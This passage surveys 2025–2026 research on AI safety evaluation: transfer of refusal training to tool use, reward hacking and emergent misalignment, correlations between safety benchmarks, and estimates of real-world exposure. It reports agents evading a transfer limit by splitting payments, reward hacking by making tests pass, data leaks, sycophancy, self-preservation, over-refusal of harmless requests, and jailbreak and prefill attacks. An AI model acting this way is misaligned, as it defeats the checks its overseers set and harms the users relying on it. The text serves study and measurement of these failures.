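Claude's large lead is hard to interpret because it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that most of the difference between models reflects how readily they use tools, not how well they reason about safety.

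That conclusion is too strong. Not calling a tool is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding runs without a tool call removes many of a careful model's successes. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that used a tool was likely to score low. A better check would be how often each model uses its tools for legitimate requests, which Gupta and colleagues reported for all five of their models.

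Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a program outside the model that checked each call against fixed rules, blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but private data appeared in their replies less often. The reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM. Li and Zhao recommend this kind of control because it doesn't rely on the model to infer what the user has authorised. Someone still has to write the rules, which is much easier for a payment limit than for an open-ended request.

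### Keeping the prompt the same

The gap in Gupta and colleagues' study may have arisen because the chat prompts and tool prompts were worded differently. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by using identical prompts and rules in both conditions and changing only whether the model had tools, including one for bank transfers. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

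Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in text. With the tool, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that presented the transfer as something else, such as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model without the tool refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it sent two payments of $1,000.

The evidence from Mistral 7B is more mixed. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral recommended rule violations in up to 18% of text cases. When the prompt described an emergency, its violation rate was 18% both with and without the tool. With the tool, it broke the rules on 76% of ambiguous requests and never on plain ones.

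Access to a tool can therefore lead to violations even when the wording stays the same. How far this applies beyond two older models and one banking task is unknown. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a violation means giving bad advice in text but attempting a payment with the tool.

### When refusal training does carry over

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides the best evidence that refusal training can affect tool use. The researchers gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool that fetches web pages. They made 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help fulfill it.

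The models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests. They fetched the same page at least 95% of the time when asked only to summarise it, so they treated harmful requests differently. Once a model had fetched a page for a harmful request, its reply was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. Of the calls made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn.

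A model could rarely use the tool and still often give harmful replies. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful replies to 67% of all harmful requests, mostly using information learned in training. A test that scored only replies that followed a tool call would have missed most of them.

Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. The training data contained no tool calls, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. Three models made far fewer harmful calls afterwards and still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of benign requests:

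| | Fall in harmful tool calls |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3 | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 points |

Mistral-Nemo went from calling the tool for about 90% of harmful requests to about 28%. The other four models gave no clean result. Two stopped calling the tool for benign requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and the smallest made fewer harmful calls but also fewer benign ones. Each model had only one training run, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

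Refusals learned only in text sometimes transfer substantially to tool use, so the claim that text safety doesn't transfer to tools is too broad. But refusing was an appropriate response to every harmful request in this experiment, and the tool could only read pages. The result doesn't show that the same training would teach a model to share one invoice instead of a whole folder.

In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Kang, Yin and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate a desktop computer. They used three kinds of examples: ordinary tasks, harmful requests for the model to refuse, and legitimate tasks with a hazard, such as a fake website, that the model has to avoid while still finishing the task.

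Training on ordinary tasks alone didn't make the model reliably avoid attacks. After training on all three kinds, it avoided 66.3% of the attacks in OS-BLIND, a test in which harmless instructions lead to harm because of the situation on the computer. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised its success rate on a separate computer-use test from 49.7% to 54.2%, while its avoidance rate fell only to 64.3%.

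The refusal examples accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, and the hazard examples helped the model remain useful. Kang and colleagues count any attack that doesn't succeed as avoided, so the score could include cases in which the model got stuck. About a third of the attacks still succeeded. Even so, the study is good evidence against Li and Zhao's claim that training can't make actions safer.

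### Reward hacking and safety training on chat prompts

In an Anthropic study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training fixed a model's behaviour in chat but left much of the problem in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a programming task's tests pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations.

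*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then applied RLHF safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. Someone who ran only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the hack is allowed, was a much more effective remedy. The model may still learn the hack, but it is less likely to connect it with breaking rules in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models.

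Their own experiments show that inoculation can leave hidden problems. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that described this behaviour. When they used the same prompt in tests on other subjects, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training data came from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic's training included reasoning and probably used the model's own output, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

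Dubiński and colleagues also found that good chat data can hide a problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer in a format that looked like code. These were small experiments with supervised fine-tuning, but they suggest why a model can pass chat tests and still misbehave in a setting that resembles its harmful training data.

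Reward hacking doesn't always have such wide effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models. The models consistently learned reward hacking, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Anthropic's result shows that chat training can leave agentic problems in place, but not how often this happens.

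### ToxiGen scores and leaked data

Few of these experiments include a toxicity benchmark. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) does, and compares ToxiGen scores with how often a model leaks confidential information while acting as an agent. Dixit trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B on different sets of tool-use examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated three of the sets.

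| Training examples | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 24.9% |

All four trained versions did worse than the original on ToxiGen and on TruthfulQA, by similar amounts. A developer could have seen from the ToxiGen results that further training had done some damage, but not that one version leaked information more than three times as often as another. A higher ToxiGen score was better in this study, so it probably used the version of the test in which a model labels statements instead of continuing them.

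Removing the harmful steps from the training examples barely changed the leak rate, while writing harmless examples from the start reduced it considerably. Dixit suggests that the instruction to produce harmful behaviour had affected the remaining steps too. The leak rates come from 1,000 runs of a single scenario and could be quite different in another. None of the versions showed scheming in a separate set of agent tests, so even a test of actions may miss a problem that another one finds.

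## Correlations between safety scores across many models

Tests of a single model can show that two safety properties come apart, but not how often this happens. To find out whether models that do well on one property tend to do well on others, researchers give many models the same tests and compare the rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in two rankings of $n$ models, and there are no ties, then

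$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Two safety scores can rise together simply because both rise with general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow capability. Ren later led the MASK study of lying under pressure. Their method has three steps:

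1. Score each model on 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescale every test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The result is a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test.
2. Find the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.
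3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculate the rank correlation between these scores and the capability scores.

For the 26 chat models in the study, the first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in the capability tests, so a single score summarises them fairly well. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the smallest Llama 2-Chat model scored −1.86. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

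| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers people would prefer, graded by a model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal decisions for different groups | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
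| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Three older robustness tests | Misleading or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Attacks on refusal training | −0.43 to −0.28 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure what many developers call alignment with human preferences, and bigger models tend to score better on both without any extra safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Similarly, if a less toxic model is also much more capable than the model it is compared with, its better TruthfulQA score may have little to do with safety training. Comparing a base model with its own chat version, as Meta did for Llama 2, largely avoids this problem.

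The more capable models in the study were more sycophantic. This has a consequence for honesty, because the correlations of two tests with capability limit how the tests can correlate with each other. If the correlations with capability are $a$ and $b$, the correlation between the tests lies within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.81 with a third measure, and sycophancy scores have a correlation of −0.67 with that same measure. If the same models took both tests, the correlation between TruthfulQA and sycophancy scores must be between −0.98 and −0.11. People often group both tests under honesty, yet models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

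Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that scored models by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. A low correlation doesn't show how safety benchmarks relate to one another either, since two tests unrelated to capability may or may not agree.

A benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on how it is scored. For BBQ, the correlation was 0.77 on questions that contain enough information to answer and −0.37 on ambiguous ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

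### A general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that safety properties correlate across models. It tests 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming (secretly pursuing other goals).

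Many scenarios increase the pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and gets back about $60. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, and later claims to have raised $2 million for an earlier company. The model passes if it keeps saying the losses are a fundamental problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings on a sample of 50.

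Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. Correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3% of cases and averaged 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would explain more than about 14% only one time in 20. Petrova and Burden call this component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

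A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the general factor.

| Behaviour | Average score | Range across models | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 2.96 | 1.28–4.96 | 0.96 |
| Resisting long-term sabotage | 3.12 | 1.32–5.00 | 0.93 |
| Protecting private data | 2.56 | 1.22–5.00 | 0.81 |
| Refusing harmful content | 4.65 | 3.79–4.79 | 0.66 |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 3.17 | 1.80–4.76 | 0.49 |

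In these results, a model's score for strategic deception is a good predictor of many of its other scores. Its score for harmful content, the behaviour closest to a toxicity benchmark, is a weaker predictor. The average harmful content score is very close to the maximum, so most of the models must have nearly the same score, and a few lower-scoring models probably account for much of the behaviour's loading. No model scored below 3.79 on harmful content, but the same models ranged from 1.22 to 5.00 on protecting private data, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored below 1.7.

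Models with high overall scores could still be weak in specific areas. Robustness was the worst category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best overall score (4.66) but scored only 3.36 on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But in their scoring, a 5 means that the model clearly supports being shut down, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models did slightly worse. With 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.49 to 0.30. The safest reading is that self-preservation scores had little relation to the general factor.

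Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, the correlation between capability and the general alignment factor was 0.72. Capability therefore accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor. The study has fewer models than behaviours, which makes the exact structure uncertain, and Petrova and Burden call for a larger replication.

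### Evidence for several factors

A larger study of different benchmarks found more than one factor. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77% and fitted well:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests, plus a test of needless refusals, on which strict models do badly.
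- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and, less obviously, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer.
- Contextual harm covers a health benchmark and an older set of harmful requests.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with the test of needless refusals, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Across these models, refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

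The two studies differ partly because they define good behaviour differently. Petrova and Burden give the highest score to responses that are both safe and helpful, so a model can't do well just by refusing. In the larger study, HarmBench rewards refusals and the test of needless refusals penalises them, so a single factor is less likely to explain the scores.

Some of the general factor could also come from the tests' shared format, since Petrova and Burden used the same kind of scenario, the same scale and the same judge for every behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlate only weakly, and that benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agree more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The judge agreed closely with human raters, so bias in the judge is unlikely to explain most of the general factor.

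Refusal provides the strongest evidence for a common trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals of many kinds of harmful request in a multilingual test and found one dominant dimension, more than seven times as large as the next. This doesn't necessarily contradict Stewart and colleagues' result on HarmBench, because HarmBench's requests differ in form as well as subject.

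Model rankings from different safety benchmarks can stop agreeing when researchers combine refusal tests with other tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared rankings from established safety tests with those from a newly generated one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.851 for refusal tests alone, but the overall correlation was close to zero when the established set also included content-moderation tests. Models that refused nearly everything produced little for the moderation classifiers to flag, which lowered their scores even though they had behaved safely.

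### Agent-safety benchmarks

For models that act through tools, the rankings agree much less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark could replace another when a developer is choosing a model. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, three of which had enough results to compare:

- R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The comparison below uses the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless.
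- InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

| | Models | Rank correlation | Range when one developer is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

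Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models with all three results, but it recognised only 4% of harmless records and resisted 32% of hidden instructions. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions in half, and the two halves ranked the models almost identically, so too few questions can't explain why the three benchmarks disagree.

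Low agreement between the benchmarks means a developer could pick a different model depending on which benchmark it used. It doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, since they test different things.

Wang and colleagues also found that AgentHarm scores correlated strongly with resistance to jailbreaks in chat (0.72 after adjustment for capability, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but only AgentHarm gives the model tools, so the correlation supports the view that refusals in chat carry over at least partly to tool use. However, two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both had scored well.

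Correlations between safety scores are unreliable when they come from only a few models. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Other studies with few models therefore need the same caution. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found no more agreement than chance (Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that Zaman and colleagues tested six models for manipulation in six environments, and that the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055. Both results agree with the larger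 audit, but neither would be convincing alone.

### Predicting what further training does

A safety score would be especially useful if it predicted how a model will behave after more training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to replies that told them what they wanted to hear, even if the advice was harmful. One trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to start smoking to stay thin.

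There were three training environments. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapist and has notes describing the user as easily influenced. In Action Advice, it is a general assistant and has to infer from the user's writing style that they want approval. In the political environment, the user wants agreement. The outcome measured is how much more harmfully the model treats exploitable users than other users.

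The table shows how each safety benchmark correlates with this outcome. A higher score means a safer model, so a benchmark that predicts the outcome well would have a strongly negative correlation.

| Safety benchmark | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
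| BBQ | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| MACHIAVELLI (unethical choices in text games) | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Calibration | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

Sycophancy scores were a good predictor in Action Advice, where the interval for the correlation was −0.87 to −0.45 and no single model accounted for the result. In the political environment the interval was −0.76 to −0.36, but leaving out one model could remove the correlation. In Therapy Talk the correlation was slightly positive (0.04 to 0.35), opposite to the expected direction. These intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Discrim-Eval scores had statistically significant correlations in two environments, but with opposite signs.

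Of the seven scores, jailbreak resistance is the closest to refusal training, and its correlation was near zero (−0.09). With only 11 models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6. The study shows that these scores aren't reliable predictors, but it can't rule out a moderate link.

In Action Advice, capability had a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome, about as strong as sycophancy's. The benchmark scores come from *Safetywashing*, where more capable models were also more sycophantic, so the sycophancy score may partly reflect capability. But in Therapy Talk, the more capable models did less harm.

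Safety training helped in Therapy Talk. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, chat models showed little or no exploitation, while two base models learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Tests before the extra training couldn't have revealed which chat models were vulnerable. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable exploitation, but after the training the 4-billion-parameter model exploited users more than even smaller models did.

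### How correlated scores can still mislead

Safety scores can correlate across models even when a good score on one property is poor evidence about another. The five models below are invented.

| Model | Toxic replies in 10,000 | Harmful requests refused | Honest under pressure | Tool tasks without an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 4 | 78% | 58% | 15% |
| C | 0 | 85% | 66% | 20% |
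| D | 3 | 91% | 74% | 25% |
| E | 1 | 96% | 82% | 30% |

The models rank in the same order on refusal, honesty and tool safety, so every correlation among these scores is 1. A principal component analysis would find one general factor that explains almost all the variance in the three scores. But model E, the best of the five, makes an unsafe call in 70% of tool tasks. Correlations compare models with one another and don't reflect the level of the scores, so they would be the same if every tool score were 10 points lower.

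The toxicity scores have a correlation of 0.30 with the other three, but this number means very little. If all five models had a true rate of 2 toxic replies in 10,000, counts from 0 to 4 would be quite normal. A second test might give 1, 0, 3, 2 and 4 toxic replies for models A to E, and the correlation would then be −0.80. The scores vary so little that chance determines most of their order, so the ranking can't be used to predict anything.

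Item response theory, the statistical method that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, expresses the same point for a single test question. If a model has a probability $P$ of passing the question, the information gained about the model is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates good models from bad ones. For a given $a$, a question that the model passes half the time provides 1,250 times as much information as one it passes 99.98% of the time. Questions that every model passes provide none, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before their analysis.

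The choice of models can hide this problem. Suppose the table included a base model that writes 2,000 toxic replies and ranks last on every other score. The correlation between toxicity and the other scores would rise from 0.30 to 0.60, although the toxicity test would be no better at ranking the five chat models. A correlation from a study that mixes base and chat models is therefore little help in choosing between two chat models.

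### One underlying trait or a shared cause

The correlations that do exist could have two explanations. Models may have an underlying trait, such as a general concern for the people they affect, that shapes many behaviours at once. Or developers who work hard on one safety property may also work hard on the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two.

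The published scores suggest that a model's safety score depends heavily on its developer. Six developers had at least three models each in the study, for a total of 21. Calculated from the overall scores, differences between these developers account for about 85% of the variance, compared with about 25% if the models were assigned to developers at random. All three Anthropic models scored above 4.3, and all three Mistral models scored below 3.2. Models from the same developer share data and training methods, so the study's 24 models provide much less independent evidence than 24 unrelated models would.

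Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they extended two of their tests to 41 model endpoints (versions of models that users reach over the internet) from 12 organisations. One test measured resistance to jailbreaks. The other measured whether a model avoids blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. This second test had valid results for 40 endpoints. They compared each safety score with capability, first across all endpoints and then within the six organisations that had at least four endpoints.

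| | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with capability, all endpoints | −0.16 (−0.54 to 0.22) | 0.34 (0.03 to 0.60) |
| Average correlation within organisations | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| Lowest and highest organisation | −1.00 and 0.71 | −0.40 and 0.80 |
| Variation linked to the organisation, adjusted for capability | 34% | 57% |

Each organisation had only four to eight endpoints, so the individual correlations are very uncertain. The estimates of the differences between organisations were more stable. When one organisation was left out at a time, they ranged from 27% to 39% for blackmail and leaks, and from 41% to 69% for jailbreaks. Models of similar capability could behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so 19% of the time. The capability measure covers only knowledge and reasoning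 questions, so some of this difference could come from other abilities.

These results fit the idea that developer effort explains the correlations, but they don't prove it, because a developer's training could also create a general trait in its models. A better test is to train a model on one property and see whether others improve too, as they should if they share an underlying trait.

In the Qwen3.5 experiments on sycophancy, refusals improved clearly only when the user applied social pressure. Some properties therefore seem to share a mechanism in certain situations, but much of the correlation across models probably comes from the developers.

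Why safety scores correlate matters to anyone who relies on a developer's record. If the correlation comes from the developer's effort, it lasts only while the developer keeps working on all the properties, and even then it can fail for a particular model. GPT-6 Astra did well on staying within its authority, but OpenAI's next model did worse.

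## Benchmark surveys and evidence from real use

Correlations between safety scores can only cover properties that have a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to find out what kinds of risk they cover, how they turn replies into a score, and how the score relates to harm outside the test.

### What most benchmarks have in common

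Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only risks that their makers defined in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, and only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Toxicity benchmarks are of the first kind, so a good score on one means that the model avoids the failures on its list. Readers need to know what is on that list, but only 72 of the benchmarks specify which risks they cover.

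Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only result for 166 benchmarks (79%). By this measure, a model that fails two requests in 100 by writing rude jokes scores the same as one that fails two in 100 by giving working instructions for making a poison. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

A failure rate also depends on which prompts are in the benchmark. If a model fails 10 of a benchmark's 100 prompts and the makers add 100 easy ones that it passes, its failure rate falls from 10% to 5% although the model hasn't changed. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling such a number an observed frequency rather than a probability.

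Finally, 143 benchmarks (68%) test only single exchanges, so they miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. A model that fails in 0.5% of its replies will fail at least once in 18% of 40-reply conversations, if the failures are independent. The share will be higher if users' persistence makes the model more likely to fail.

These percentages describe published benchmarks, not the tests that developers rely on most, and they give an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. A developer can also run many narrow tests that together cover much more than any single test, although ten tests of single exchanges don't measure how a model behaves in long conversations.

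### From a refusal rate to exposure in use

A refusal rate treats every kind of harmful request as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is the share of real messages that contain such a request. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a suite of harmful requests based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), the collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The last column below is recalculated from the other two.

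| | Refused | Share of messages | Fulfilled requests per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the estimated exposure to sexual content is about 1,000 times the exposure to self-harm content.

The paper's main table has an error in two rows, where it seems to have swapped the refusal rates and exposures for violence and sexual content. It lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and an exposure of 0.0115 for violence, and 0.848 and 0.0012 for sexual content. With those refusal rates, the formula would give exposures of about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. The paper's appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and its exposures follow from the formula. The error remains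 in the third version of the paper, whose text also gives violence the higher exposure. The table above follows the appendix.

The corrected numbers still depend heavily on which conversations are used to measure prevalence. WildChat warns that the free, anonymous chatbot access it offered may have attracted people with toxic requests. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations users chose to share, the same classifier put sexual content at 0.08%. At that prevalence, the estimate for Claude 3 Haiku falls from 11,500 per million to about 155.

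The formula also combines two different sets of requests. AIR-Bench's prompts are meant to be clearly risky, while a message that a classifier flags as sexual may ask for a love scene in a novel. A model could reasonably refuse the AIR-Bench prompts and write the love scene, and granting a request isn't always harmful.

The logged replies in WildChat allow a rough check of the formula. For four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it gives a total exposure of 3.3% to 4.4% over the four categories, which is fairly close, for such crude arithmetic, to the 5.18% of chatbot replies that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. Because the prevalences come from the same logs, the check mainly tests whether the benchmark's refusal rates hold for real requests, and it would work less well for a different group of users.

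Scoring logged replies directly avoids the formula, but the result still depends on the choice of scorer. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flagged 3.91% of the same replies, and both tools flagged 2.50%. Detoxify flagged more user messages than OpenAI's service did, but fewer replies. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from five chatbot platforms, found the same pattern on four of the five platforms for user messages and on four for replies. Switching tools could therefore change the answer to whether chatbots are more toxic than their users.

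Scored the same way throughout, the logs show good evidence of progress. In April and May 2023, the scorers rated a larger share of replies than of users' messages as toxic. The share of toxic replies then dropped sharply and kept falling, which *WildChat* attributes mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. Users may have changed their habits too, but the fall is consistent with the large improvements that OpenAI and Meta reported on toxicity benchmarks that year.

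Toxic replies were also very unevenly spread. A jailbreak called Narotica, which asks for explicit stories, appears 3,903 times in the logs but came from only 211 users, and about 62% of the replies to it were toxic. The average toxicity rate over all messages is much higher than what most people see, though lower than what a few determined users can get.

The formula is unreliable when a separate filter blocks prompts before they reach the model. In tests for *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the suite, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores because the companies' filters blocked every prompt. The formula then gives an exposure of zero at any prevalence. That could be roughly right for a product with the same filter and similar requests, but it doesn't measure the model's own behavior or cover requests that the filter would let through.

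### Severity and harms that no request signals

An exposure figure counts a bad reply about self-harm the same as a sexually explicit story. Comparing the risks requires multiplying each exposure figure by the average damage per reply. The sexual-content figure is about 1,050 times the self-harm figure, so self-harm would be the larger risk if a bad reply about it did, on average, more than about 1,050 times as much damage. Most people would find that plausible because the worst result is a death, but no benchmark score can show whether it is true.

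Where harm has a price, one can at least attempt the sum. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized service in a year:

$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000$$

The calculation uses the model's failure rate on HarmBench, the share of relevant jailbreak requests, the chance that a violation leads to legal action, the number of queries per year and the average damages. Several of these are guesses, so the result is meaningful only as an order of magnitude. It still shows that a failure rate of 0.6% can lead to a real cost, and that the benchmark doesn't measure most of the factors that determine that cost.

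Multiplying a test result by the number of users gives an estimate of total potential harm, not the risk in each conversation. Yu and colleagues also built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because ChatGPT had 59% of the assumed use and Claude 3%. The burden per conversation was higher for Claude. A regulator might care most about the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

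Even with perfect data on prevalence and severity, the formula would miss harm that follows from ordinary requests, because it starts with harmful ones. When someone asks what a chatbot thinks of their plan to stop taking a medicine, a moderation service has little reason to flag the message, and a refusal isn't the right reply. If the model praises the plan, neither the refusal rate nor the prevalence changes. The formula also misses false statements, careless tool calls and unequal treatment of names for the same reason.

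### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update with this kind of fault to ChatGPT users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

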